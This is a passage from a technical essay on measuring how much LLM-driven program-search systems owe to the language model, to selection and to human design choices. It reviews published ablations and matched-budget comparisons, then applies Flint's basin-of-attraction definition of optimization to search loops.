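The starting construction strongly affects the bit count. A program that returned its starting construction unchanged would tie the current record, and a language model could write such a program on almost any attempt. To measure what one program adds, an experimenter would have to start it and its competitors from the same construction, then count only the programs that do at least as well.

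### Agents that experiment before submitting

AgenticEvolve makes the proposer harder to separate from selection, because the model can test its ideas before submitting them to the evaluator. Each island has an agent that keeps a continuous conversation, edits a program, and can run up to ten experiments before each submission. Peng and colleagues compared this system with a No-analysis version, which removes the experiments but keeps the conversation, archive, islands and number of submissions.

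One of their tasks was online bin packing. The score was the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum, so lower is better. Each search made 90 submissions, and each average comes from five runs.

| Language model | With experiments | Without | Cost per run, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.42 | 5.54 | $1.08, $0.42 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.46 | 6.30 | $4.48, $0.56 |
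| Qwen3.8-Flash | 3.70 | 5.98 | $3.69, $0.34 |

All three differences are statistically significant. The comparison matches the number of submissions but not the cost. At equal cost, the agents with experiments still did better on bin packing, but on a job-scheduling task, the agents without experiments did better at small budgets.

Peng and colleagues traced one agent's work up to its first submission. The agent generated 400 sequences of items and ran the standard rule on them, which puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it. Gaps too small for any item made up 58% of the wasted space. The agent then wrote a rule that estimates how much space each placement will eventually waste, and adjusted 13 numbers in it by trial on the same sequences. On the hidden test set, the excess fell from 6.55% to 5.39%.

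The agent chose the 13 numbers by running candidates and keeping those that scored better, which is selection even though the scores came from the agent's own data rather than the official evaluator. The system's record shows this as a single proposal, so a simple count would wrongly credit the model with the entire improvement.

In one equation-discovery problem, agents ran the same search on both sides of the boundary between model and selection. They had to recover a formula for population growth from data, including the frequency of a periodic term. The standard fitting routine failed to find the frequency when it was a free parameter. When agents could run experiments, all three scanned possible frequencies on the training data, and two submitted the exact form of the equation on their first attempt. When they could not, one agent submitted trial frequencies to the evaluator and used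 the returned errors to choose the next. It started this at its 54th submission and reached the required accuracy at its 107th.

Fixing a number between 0 and 1 to five decimal places takes about 17 bits, wherever the search happens. If we count only official evaluations as selection, these bits are credited to the model when the agent can run its own experiments and to selection when it can't. Over all twelve equations, the agents with experiments made 316 submissions and those without made 3,988, but these counts leave out the agents' own tests, so the difference is a poor measure of how much testing took place. Counting every test that influenced a choice, including the agent's own, would be more accurate.

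The No-analysis comparison measures how much experiments add to an otherwise complete system. On bin packing with DeepSeek, experiments reduced the excess by 2.12 percentage points. To find a Shapley share for experiments, Peng's team would also have had to test them without the language model and without the archive's selection, but it isn't clear what would design the experiments without a language model.

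### Language models that choose what to evaluate

A language model can also do part of the selecting. Evaluations that train a machine-learning model can take hours, while writing another candidate takes little time. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) therefore had one model, Qwen3.6-27B, write 15 candidates from one parent and then judge a knockout tournament to choose which one to run. In each match, the model compared the plans and code of two candidates and could also see earlier solutions with their scores.

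The test covered 20 machine-learning tasks, with ten 24-hour runs per task, each on one graphics processor. A score of 1 on a task matches the best published result for that task.

| How the system chose among 15 candidates | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| Language model reads the code | 0.711 |
| Language model also runs small pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| Run all 15 and keep the best on validation data | 0.748 |

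The last row is a reference point rather than a practical method, because the 24 hours exclude the time spent on the 14 rejected candidates. The judge that only read code achieved about 42% of that row's gain over random choice, and the judge with pilot experiments achieved about 70%.

Choosing the top-ranked of 15 candidates supplies at most 2.6 bits, by the same formula as for best-of-*n* sampling. A judge that always picked the longest program would supply as many bits as a perfect judge, but those bits would be of little use. Their usefulness depends on how closely the judge's ranking follows the real scores. A judge can predict those scores from knowledge in its weights and from the results of earlier evaluations, so its choices draw on both the model and past selection.

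Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted this tournament to circle packing and compared it with their own system, EvoAlloc, in which a language model decides whether to evaluate or discard each candidate, one at a time. The model follows written guidelines, which it revises as results come in. All the methods ran within ShinkaEvolve, which otherwise evaluates every candidate that passes its basic checks. Each method had 150 full evaluations per run. The scores are averages over five runs, with standard deviations.

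| Method | Sum of radii | Candidates written | Tokens, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve, no filter | 2.343 ± 0.254 | 150 | 6.1 |
| Random discarding | 2.404 ± 0.184 | – | – |
| Tournament among 15 | 2.390 ± 0.186 | 2,250 | 121.3 |
| EvoAlloc | 2.547 ± 0.030 | 243 | 10.9 |

Random discarding drops half the candidates without looking at them. It should add nothing when the number of evaluations is fixed, yet its average was 0.061 above ShinkaEvolve's. The tournament's advantage of 0.047 is smaller than this gap, so it is not evidence that the judge chose well. EvoAlloc's advantage over random discarding is larger, at 0.143, and its runs were far more consistent, but each method had only five runs.

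The budgets were equal in evaluations but not in tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. On average, the tournament reached ShinkaEvolve's final score after 67 evaluations instead of 148, but it used 41.4 million tokens instead of 6.1 million to get there. A researcher whose evaluations take a lot of compute might accept this trade, but it is a poor one for circle packing, where an evaluation usually takes little. EvoAlloc also had help from previous ShinkaEvolve runs, because its first guidelines came from 50 of their results. Dai and colleagues didn't count the compute those runs used.

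A filter can also discard good programs, and a discarded program can never become a parent. To check for this, EvoAlloc evaluates a random 30% of the candidates it would otherwise reject. On circle packing, it tested 296 of them, and 91 improved on their parents. Of these, 22 were better than anything the search had found so far. The search probably lost similar programs among the rejected candidates it never tested.

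In these systems, dividing the credit by where the information came from makes more sense, because an experimenter can no longer switch the model and selection on and off separately. Knowledge in the weights before the search began counts toward the model, while anything learned by running candidates counts toward selection, even if a language model uses it to decide. By this rule, the judge that only reads code still mixes both sources, since it can see earlier scores. Foster's team could estimate the two shares by hiding those scores from the judge in some runs.

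### The people who design the search

These divisions give no credit to the people who choose the evaluator, the starting program, the prompt and the set of programs that the search can reach. Gideoni and colleagues compared the effect of searching with the effect of changing the problem's formulation. On their problem from mathematical analysis, search alone improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. With the wider class of functions, the bound improved to 0.3482, a step about 20 times as large. Human experts had designed both formulations.

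People also contribute through the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing mentions the best known sum, suggests larger circles near the center, and recommends particular numerical optimizers. Gideoni and colleagues ran the system three times with this prompt and three times with one that contained little such advice. The system matched its published score in all three runs with the default prompt but in only one of the other three. If the prompt made no difference, three of the four successes would still land in the default-prompt runs one time in five, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

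Expert advice fits into the bit count fairly easily, as a third part to switch on and off. This means testing eight versions of the search instead of four and averaging over six orders for the Shapley value. A new formulation is harder to include. If the old class of functions contains nothing better than 0.3521, the model's chance of reaching 0.3482 within it is zero, so the change of formulation counts as infinitely many bits. The gain in score is finite, but it can't be added to the bits from the model and from selection.

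## What happens when selection or the model is removed or replaced

Fully dividing the credit between the model and selection requires four versions of the same search: one with both, one with only the model, one with only selection, and one with neither. Published experiments cover only part of this design. Most keep a language model and remove some of the selection, or keep the search and replace one language model with another.

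### Tests from 2023 to 2025

Romera-Paredes and colleagues also ran FunSearch with StarCoder, an open model. They reported that the choice of model made little difference as long as the model was trained on enough code.

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time and tested each version on fast matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem (finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one). In the version without evolution, every prompt contained the same starting program. In another version, only the smaller language model wrote code. Every removal lowered AlphaEvolve's scores for a given amount of compute.

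Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the largest early comparison in *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design*. They tested four search methods on four problems, with up to nine language models and five runs each. The problems were admissible sets, the traveling salesman problem and two versions of online bin packing. The methods were FunSearch, two more elaborate systems called EoH and ReEvo, and a very simple search of their own, which shows the model the best program so far and replaces that program whenever the model writes a better one.

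To test the model without a loop, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly gave GPT-3.5 the same prompt asking for programs. Even with 100,000 responses, its top programs were far from the best known results, and the simple search did better on average with only 500 responses. Extra responses barely improved the single best program. We should expect this slow progress, because drawing 200 times as many programs adds only about 7.6 bits of selection.

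Replacing the model hardly affected the results of independent sampling. With 10,000 responses each, the best programs from eight of the nine models were between 4.2% and 4.6% away from the best known results, averaged over the four problems. GPT-4 did slightly worse than a DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion parameters. The ninth model, UniXcoder, which is older and has 0.3 billion parameters, was 9.15% away. But in the search methods, the choice of model made a large difference on three of the four problems. Improving an existing program may take abilities that writing one from a fixed prompt doesn't test.

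Zhang and colleagues concluded that language models alone are not enough for these problems. The models they used are now several generations old, and later experiments only partly support this conclusion.

### Independent sampling for the same money

A search loop often makes hundreds of attempts, so comparing it with a single response from the model is unfair. A matched budget removes this advantage by giving every method the same number of proposals, evaluations or dollars. Gideoni and colleagues allowed $20 per method on each of nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper.

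The simplest method tested was independent sampling from a fixed prompt. In sequential conditioned sampling, the model writes 20 programs per generation. From the second generation on, each prompt contains three programs chosen at random from those that ran successfully in the previous generation. After ten generations, the method starts again from nothing. ShinkaEvolve, which selects parents partly by score, ran for 500 to 800 generations of one program each.

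| Problem (better direction) | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |
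| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance (lower) | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions (higher) | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Circle packing (higher) | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six, with two ties in each count. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so a repeat could change the counts. The two sampling methods also used only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while ShinkaEvolve mixed it with cheaper Gemini models. When Gideoni and colleagues matched the number of programs instead of dollars, the sampling methods did only slightly worse.

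Both simple methods still use selection because they return the best program of the whole run, even though they don't choose parents by score. The best of 2,000 independent programs carries an average of 11.8 bits of selection relative to the model.

Gideoni and colleagues did not calculate bits, but their data allow a rough estimate. They eventually drew 2,000 independent programs per problem, more than the $20 budget covered. On the five problems where independent sampling trailed ShinkaEvolve, none of the 2,000 matched ShinkaEvolve's result, so that result carries at least 9.4 bits relative to the model. This lower limit doesn't show that the loop helped, since the best of 500 to 800 independent draws would reach about 10 bits on average.

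The number of wins is better evidence. If ShinkaEvolve's programs were no better than fresh draws, its best program would have at most a 2/7 chance of beating the best of 2,000 fresh draws on any one problem. It won on five of the seven problems that didn't end in a tie, and that many wins would happen by chance at most about 2% of the time. So the loop probably did better than independent sampling would have with the same number of programs. But sequential sampling also did well, so the advantage may come from showing the model earlier programs rather than from choosing them by score.

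No method with a $20 budget came close to AlphaEvolve on the kissing number problem. Both simple methods stopped at 438 spheres, while AlphaEvolve reached 593, one more than the previous record. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown but was probably much larger, and its users supplied more expert knowledge, so the comparison can't separate the effects of money, expert knowledge and the search method. Gideoni and colleagues observe that models tend to write out the sphere positions directly instead of extending a known construction.

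Gideoni and colleagues also tested the methods on ALE-Bench LITE, ten difficult optimization tasks. Each method generated 50 programs per task, and both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten. Fifty programs may be too few for a loop that usually edits one program at a time. They suggest that editing parts of a file may be less efficient than rewriting it, or that building on one program after another may commit the search to a poor path.

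The results were different in ten machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, where each method had 24 hours on one graphics processor. Sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system designed for such competitions, in six of them, and independent sampling did so in only two. First attempts almost never ran, so both sampling methods also used error messages to repair each program until it worked. In a further test on designing agents for math questions, noisy scores misled all the automated methods.

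### Choosing the programs in the prompt at random

In *DeltaEvolve*, Jiang, Ding and Zhu (2026) found that a search does need parents chosen by score, although the success of sequential sampling suggests otherwise. They ran OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, on five tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and o3-mini. One version hid the scores from the model but still chose the programs in the prompt by score. Another showed the scores but chose the programs at random from the search history. Higher scores are better throughout.

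| Task | Standard | Scores hidden | Programs chosen at random | Independent sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box optimization | 2.642 | 2.578 | 1.429 | 0.416 |
| Hexagon packing | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.786 | 0.491 |
| Symbolic regression | 3.265 | 3.179 | 2.576 | 1.853 |
| Equation solver | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.803 | 0.751 |
| Fast convolution | 0.897 | 0.911 | 0.550 | 0.804 |

Hiding the scores had little effect, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that the score passage had the least influence on the model's code. Choosing programs at random lowered the result on all five tasks. Random choice still beat independent sampling on four of them, so even unselected examples seem to help. It did worse than independent sampling on the convolution task, perhaps because poor examples led the model to write poor programs.

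The independent-sampling figures should be read with some caution. On black-box optimization, the standard system used 4.7 times as many tokens as independent sampling. Giving independent sampling the same number of tokens would add about 2.2 bits of selection. Jiang and colleagues report exactly the same token counts for independent sampling with OpenAI's models and with Google's on every task, which separate runs would be very unlikely to produce. The main comparison uses the best of three runs and gives no measure of spread.

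Several differences could explain why random choice worked for Gideoni and colleagues but not for Jiang and colleagues. Sequential sampling draws its examples only from programs that ran successfully in the last generation, and it restarts every ten generations. The two studies also used different models. An experimenter could test the effect of score-based choice directly by running sequential sampling twice, once with random examples and once with the three best programs of each generation.

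### A task on which the loop kept improving

*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari, 2026) applied program search to mobile networks. The programs divide a base station's radio capacity among "slices", groups of users with different needs. In the main simulation, four slices have guaranteed speeds, and the remaining users share the rest of the capacity. The signals fade at different times, and there is never enough capacity to meet all four guarantees at once, so a program has to choose which to meet at each moment.

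Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 64 programs per run, with ten runs per method. Prompting alone used the same prompt for all 64. Evolution from scratch started with 16 programs written from that prompt, followed by 12 rounds of four edits, with parents drawn evenly from the top four programs. Both methods returned the program that scored best on 16 simulated signal histories. The researchers then tested that program on 200 new histories.

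On the new histories, prompting alone averaged 0.158 and evolution averaged 0.327. These scores are 16% and 32% of the way from a simple fixed rule to a policy that sees the true signal. The runs varied a lot, with standard deviations of 0.160 for prompting and 0.192 for evolution. The difference of 0.169 has a standard error of about 0.08, so the evidence that evolution does better is fairly good but not overwhelming.

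Prompting alone gained little after its first few proposals, while evolution kept improving. The formula for best-of-*n* sampling predicts the slowdown in prompting alone. Sixteen draws supply 4.9 bits on average, and another 48 add only two more. Evolution used its next 48 proposals to build on programs that had already done well.

A loop may help more on this task than on the mathematical problems. The prompt didn't explain how signal quality determines the speed that a given share of capacity provides, which a good program needs to estimate. Independent prompts contain no evidence about this, but each editing prompt included the parent's score and a summary of how often each slice had received its guaranteed speed. On the mathematical problems, a single program could also do much of the searching itself by running a numerical optimizer for up to five minutes, whereas a network program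 only applies its rule.

Model strength and budget also differed between the two studies, and nobody has tested these explanations separately. In the network study, evolution added both parent selection and detailed feedback, so the result can't be credited to parent selection alone.

### Starting programs, prompts and problem formulations

Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari also gave the loop five different starting programs, again with 64 proposals and ten runs for each.

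| Starting program | Starting score | Average result on new histories |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.327 |
| Fixed thresholds | −0.048 | 0.529 |
| Simple greedy rule | 0.204 | 0.608 |
| Program labeled "prompting seed" | 0.297 | 0.436 |
| Hand-written expert rule | 0.541 | 0.677 |
| Champion of an earlier search | 0.678 | 0.712 |

The starting score is the worst result on the 16 search histories, so it isn't directly comparable with the last column. Even the weakest starting program helped a lot. It contains the formula linking signal quality to speed, which the task prompt left out, so it may have helped by supplying that formula rather than by being a good program.

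A higher starting score did not always lead to a better result. On the search histories, the greedy rule rose from 0.204 to 0.564, while the prompting seed rose only from 0.297 to 0.394. The greedy rule has 40 lines of code and the prompting seed has 134, but they also contain different knowledge. The champion improved only from 0.678 to 0.681. Most of its score came from an earlier search, so a fair budget would include the proposals used in that search.

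A starting program also accounts for most of the main result in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026). The search improved ten records for packing between 101 and 114 circles, for $27.72 in language-model costs, but the starting solver had beaten all ten before the model made its first proposal. The system then asked Claude Fable 5.1 for a new version of the whole solver 14 times and kept each version that raised the total score.

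The ten old records total 51.81 and the final packings for the same problems total 54.41, a gain of 2.59 when computed from unrounded totals. Over all 12 packing problems in the run, the loop raised the total by 0.59, from 59.39 to 59.98. At least three-quarters of the gain over the old records therefore came from the starting solver. Nearly all of the loop's improvement came in the first five iterations, which cost about $5.

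The old records were also weak. The record for 102 circles was 5.055, lower than the 5.164 for 101. Adding a tiny circle in a gap of the 101-circle packing would have beaten it. Sander ran no control without the loop, so we don't know whether 14 independent rewrites of the starting solver would have done as well.

The same advice in the prompt can affect methods differently. Gideoni and colleagues gave the simple methods the expert hints that had seemed to help ShinkaEvolve with circle packing, and both did worse. Independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential sampling from 2.6359 to 2.621. They suspect the hints were written to correct ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes.

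Other help did improve independent sampling, which matched ShinkaEvolve's best packing with 1,000 programs when the prompt included a function for computing the largest legal radii. Giving every method the same prompt is therefore not enough for a fair comparison if the prompt was developed for one of them. For their main comparison, Gideoni and colleagues used prompts with as little expert advice as possible.

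Another way to supply knowledge is to search the literature before writing code. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) reports that 100 iterations of evolution alone raised a score only from 0.791 to 0.797. A system with a research step did clearly better, but it also had a separate debugging agent, so research may not explain the whole improvement.

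The way people formulate the problem can matter more than any of these choices. All three methods improved on the uncertainty inequality, a problem from mathematical analysis, after Gideoni and colleagues reformulated it. The original formulation builds a function from four terms, while theirs allows eight and rescales them to reduce numerical errors.

They also tried making the set of possible solutions smaller. In Erdős's overlap problem, all three methods reached 0.3824 when the solution was limited to a function with ten steps, compared with a best known value of 0.3809. In circle packing, all three methods also got the same score when each radius was limited to 0.1. The paper gives that score as 2.514, which is probably a misprint for 2.541, because the grid with one extra circle obeys the limit and scores 2.5414.

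Such ties suggest that every method has reached the best result the formulation allows. If so, the final scores can't show which search is better, but an experimenter can still compare how many proposals each method needed to reach that result.

### Replacing the model

Proof search gives the clearest recent comparison of stronger and weaker models. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write proofs in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks every logical step. The full system combines Gemini 3.1 Pro with an archive of unfinished proofs and AlphaProof, a system trained to prove theorems. Because a proof either passes or fails, selection has no intermediate score to use. A cheaper language model therefore ranks the unfinished proofs, and the search uses these rankings to choose which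 ones to show the proposer.

The full system solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators. Tsoukalas and colleagues then tried a basic agent without the archive or AlphaProof on the same nine. The agent runs as separate copies that share nothing with each other. Each copy writes a proof, reads the compiler's error messages and revises its work. If it runs out of turns, it adds notes on what it learned and continues from there in the next episode.

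The basic agent also solved all nine problems. The full system cost between a fifth and half as much as the basic agent on two of the hardest problems, but about twice as much on the rest. The basic agent solved none when Gemini 3.0 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite replaced its stronger model. AlphaProof alone also solved none.

The basic agent solved all nine problems without the archive and AlphaProof, but none with a weaker model. This suggests that the model mattered more, but the comparison is incomplete. Tsoukalas and colleagues don't report results for the weaker models with the full system, which might have made up for some of their weakness. They also chose the nine problems because the full system had solved them. Across all 353 problems, the basic agent might solve fewer than the full system, or solve some that the full system missed.

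The basic agent doesn't isolate the model's knowledge either, because each revision depends on the compiler's feedback on the last one. If we count information from running candidates as selection, the basic agent still receives plenty of selection.

We can convert the costs to bits by counting successes per dollar. The basic agent's attempts are independent, so an agent that doubles its successes per dollar saves one bit of repeated sampling. On this measure, the full system gained between 1 and 2.3 bits on the two hard problems and lost about one bit on the others. These figures combine the effects of evolution and AlphaProof.

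Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari swapped models in a smaller version of their network task, with one guaranteed slice and one group of other users. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's programs failed to load or run 65% of the time, compared with 5% for Claude's. This difference alone makes each Claude proposal about 2.7 times as likely to produce a working program, an advantage of 1.4 bits.

The best Gemini program also had a bug that kept it from giving up capacity when the guaranteed slice lost its signal. On real radio equipment it left the other users 38.6 megabits per second, while the Claude program left them 228.6. The test covered only one evolved program from each model, so the gap may partly reflect luck.

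On the same task, the two models together wrote 144 programs without the loop. None beat a fixed division of capacity, which scores 0.9300. The evolved Claude program scored 0.9398. This result implies that beating the fixed division takes at least 5.6 bits relative to this mixture of models. The study didn't match the number of proposals in this comparison, so the loop may have had more attempts.

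A small test of prompt wording shows why some bits don't improve the score. When the prompt stated the facts about the network confidently, 13 of 20 programs included a rule for giving up capacity, compared with 3 of 20 when the prompt hedged. The confident wording therefore supplied about 2.1 bits toward including such a rule. But only the evolutionary search produced a rule with a correctly placed threshold.

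The parts of a search may also depend on each other. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another open-source system and, based on component-removal tests, attributes its results to the combination of parts rather than to any single operator. This agrees with the study by Zhang and colleagues, where the choice of model mattered more inside a loop than in independent sampling.

### The missing versions of the search

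The following table shows which versions the five comparative studies ran. In every one, a language model wrote the candidates.

| Study | Independent sampling | Earlier attempts shown without ranking | Loop with ranked programs | Random mutation in place of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Gideoni and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
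| Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No |

None of these papers replaced the model with random mutation while keeping the same archive, evaluator and budget, and none ran random mutation without selection. Half of the full design is missing, so nobody can calculate Shapley shares from these results.

The version with a language model and no selection is also missing, although part of it would be easy to add. Independent sampling already produces unselected programs, so researchers could report their average score alongside the best one. An unselected lineage would need new runs.

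These studies also provide little evidence about how the model and the loop interact. A useful experiment would give a weak and a strong model the same budget, both with and without the loop. Zhang and colleagues came closest to this, but they used models from 2024 and earlier. A larger gain for the weak model would mean that the loop compensates for a lack of skill, while a larger gain for the strong model would probably be due to its skill at improving existing programs.

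Researchers could calculate more bit counts from data they already have. In the main network simulation, prompting alone produced 640 programs over ten runs. Counting how many reached an evolved program's score would give that score's tail probability under the model. If none did, the evolved program would carry at least 7.7 bits. Neither average scores nor a list of the best results is enough for this calculation.

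Even complete records of this kind would measure optimization only relative to a language model. They wouldn't show how much the model contributed compared with random valid programs, because nobody measured how often such programs reach the same scores. None of these studies measured an equivalent of the illustrative 110 bits for the circle grid.

Adding random mutation would make the choice of budget especially important. A random edit costs almost nothing to generate, so a genetic-programming run could try far more programs for $20 than a language model could. If both made the same number of proposals, most of the random ones would probably crash. An experimenter could run one comparison with equal proposals to measure how much better the model's edits are, and another with equal spending to test whether they are worth the money.

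## The search loop as a system with a target and a basin of attraction

Robustness, the second measure of optimization, is how well a search recovers from a disturbance partway through, such as someone deleting the best program after 500 evaluations. The experiments described so far don't measure this, because they compare whole runs that differed from the start. The usual starting point for studying robustness is Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020).

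### A program that recovers from interference

Flint begins with a short Python program that computes the square root of 2. It looks for the number *x* that minimizes (*x*² − 2)², using gradient descent, which means that it repeatedly moves *x* a small distance in the direction in which the function falls. Starting from 1, each step replaces *x* with

$$x - 0.001\times 4x(x^2-2),$$

and the program stops when the slope, 4*x*(*x*² − 2), is almost zero.

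If someone pauses the program with a debugger and overwrites *x* with 5, the following steps bring *x* back down and the program still outputs 1.41421356. Most software doesn't recover like this. Overwriting a variable in a running web server, for example, will probably crash the server or produce a wrong response.

Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve from any state in a large set, the basin of attraction, toward a smaller set of target states, and that continues to do so when something disturbs it on the way. A team of builders with their materials qualifies, because if someone removes a few walls at night, the team puts them back the next day. Rolling billiard balls don't qualify, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. A satellite doesn't qualify either, because it stays in its new orbit after a push. Unlike Yudkowsky's count, which measures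 how improbable the final state is, this definition depends on whether the system would still have arrived there after a disturbance.

The formula for each step shows that the basin in the square-root example is smaller than the one given in the essay, which includes every number the computer can represent. Any positive starting value up to about 15.8 leads to the right answer. Starting at −1 leads to −1.414, which minimizes the function equally well. At zero the slope is zero, so the program stops immediately and outputs 0. If *x* starts at 100, the next value is about −3,900, and the values keep growing in size until the program crashes. The definition still holds, since Flint says that every basin has an edge.

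### Robustness, duality and retargetability

The essay proposes three ways to describe an optimizing system. One is robustness, the number of dimensions along which we can disturb the system without changing where it ends up, and how large a disturbance it can absorb along each. The square-root program tolerates large changes to *x*, but changing the step size from 0.001 to 1 sends its estimates toward infinity. Extra machinery can add robustness in some dimensions and remove it in others. A robot that pushes a ball down a valley can lift it over barriers that would stop a ball on its own, but one flipped bit in the robot's memory may disable it.

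Duality is the extent to which we can separate the part of a system that optimizes from the part it optimizes. A robot moving a vase is highly dual, but a tree is not, because no separate part directs its growth toward full size, even when it regrows from a stump.

A system is retargetable if a tiny change can give it a different target while leaving it just as good at reaching targets. In the square-root program, changing the subtracted 2 to a 3 in the slope formula makes the program compute the square root of 3.

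Program search is very retargetable. The same loop can pack circles or build cap sets if the user supplies a different evaluator and task description, and negating the score would make it search for the worst legal packing. In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Krakovna and Kumar (2021) suspect that retargetability conflicts with robustness. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules about their neighbors, and people have built working computers in it. Such a computer is easy to retarget by changing its input, so it can't be robust to disturbances that change its input. Likewise, a search loop that is easy to redirect through its evaluator can't easily be protected from errors in that evaluator.

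FunSearch is also fairly dual, meaning that the part that optimizes is mostly separate from the part being optimized. Its programs change constantly, while the model weights, the evaluator and the selection rules stay fixed. The separation is less clear when a system trains the model during the search, or when the programs run searches of their own.

*The optimization toolbox*, a draft essay, suggests locating the optimizing part of a system by experiment. In the Game of Life, one would change a few cells at a time, rerun the system and see which changes stop it from reaching its target. The draft warns that a change in an empty area might create a moving pattern that later destroys the optimizer, which wouldn't show that the empty area had been doing the optimizing. Similarly, a corrupted file could stop a search loop by filling the disk.

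### The state of a search loop

Flint insists on analyzing the complete physical system, not only the variable being optimized. For program search, the state therefore includes everything that affects how the run continues, including the machine. The last column of the table follows from the design of these systems, not from experiments.

| State variable | Example of a perturbation | Does the loop replace it? |
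|---|---|---|
| Current parents and children | A new bug in a child program | Yes, in a later cycle |
| Archive | Deletion of half the programs | New programs refill it, but they may be worse |
| Prompt | A garbled copy of the parent | Yes, unless the damage is in the template or the archive |
| Model weights | A switch to a weaker model | Not if the weights are frozen |
| Evaluator | A minus sign in front of the score | No |
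| Selection rules | Random choice of parents | No |
| Hardware | A power cut | No |

Some systems need further entries, such as the agent's conversation in AgenticEvolve, which affects the agent's next edit, and the best construction so far in AlphaEvolve's search mode, which is the starting point for the next program.

The target set can contain all states in which the archive holds a program that scores above a threshold. The scores have to come from an untouched copy of the evaluator. Otherwise, a bug that returned 3 for every program would put every state with a non-empty archive in the target set.

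A system can also reach a target without staying there. Krakovna and Kumar say that a process "achieves" a property if it has the property at some step, and "fixes" it if it has the property at every step from some point on. If nothing disturbs it, a loop that never discards its best program fixes the target as soon as it achieves it. If someone can delete the archive, the loop may reach the target and then lose it. Reaching the target once is enough for a user who saves a copy of each new best program, so the calculations below use "achieves".

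A review posted under Flint's essay points out that a system is either in a target set or outside it, whereas improbability comes in degrees. In circle packing, a loop that lost its archive might still have time to reach 2.63 but not 2.6358. An experimenter should therefore test recovery at several thresholds.

### Recovery probability

Let *x* be the state of the loop just before a perturbation *d*, and *d*(*x*) the state just after it. If *A* is the target set and *B* is the number of evaluations left, the recovery probability is

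$$R(x,d,B)=P\big(\text{the loop reaches } A \text{ within } B \text{ evaluations from } d(x)\big).$$

To estimate the recovery probability, an experimenter could save the full state of a run, make many copies, disturb half of them, and continue them all with different random seeds. Comparing the two halves shows how much of the failure rate comes from the disturbance. For example, undisturbed FunSearch runs found the 512-vector cap set 3% of the time, so a recovery probability of 3% for that target might mean that the disturbance did no harm.

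We can then define the basin as all states from which the loop reaches the target within *B* evaluations with at least a chosen probability, such as one half. The basin shrinks as *B* decreases, so a state inside it early in a run may be outside it near the end, when fewer evaluations remain.

A single recovery probability also doesn't show how the system fails. *The optimization toolbox* proposes an experiment with a glider gun, a Game of Life pattern that keeps producing small moving patterns called gliders. The experiment is to flip a single cell, run the system for 1,000 steps, count the gliders, and repeat for every cell. The draft predicts that most flips would either do no damage or stop almost all glider production. For a search loop, an experimenter could delete 10%, 50% or 90% of the archive and see whether the recovery probability falls gradually or all at once.

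### Why the budget has to be finite

Without a limit on evaluations, almost every search loop would have the same basin, namely every state in which it can still run. Suppose that in any state, the proposer has at least a probability *ε* of writing a program that reaches the target. The chance that *B* proposals in a row all miss is then at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^B,$$

which approaches zero as *B* grows. The loop eventually reaches the target from any starting point, and if it keeps its best program, it stays there.

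A language model with frozen weights meets this condition in theory if its sampling temperature is above zero and nothing cuts off unlikely fragments. It then gives every fragment some probability at every step, so it could write any program that fits within the length limit. Prompts also have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them, and the lowest chance of success among them can serve as *ε*.

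A machine that types random characters has the same unlimited basin, so we can't use the basin to tell which system searches better. The systems differ in how long they take to reach the target. If *ε* is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a system that makes a billion proposals per second needs about 40 trillion years on average.

Flint considers a time limit for nearly the opposite reason. An isolated physical system eventually runs out of power and decays, so it can't stay at its target forever. Flint's remedies include assuming an outside power supply and requiring only that the system tends toward its target "up to time T".

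The square-root program shows how a step limit can prevent recovery from a disturbance. Starting from 1, the program takes about 1,300 steps to meet its stopping rule. With a limit of 2,000 steps, it recovers if someone resets *x* to 1 after 500 steps. If the reset comes after 1,000 steps, it reaches the limit before it reaches the required precision.

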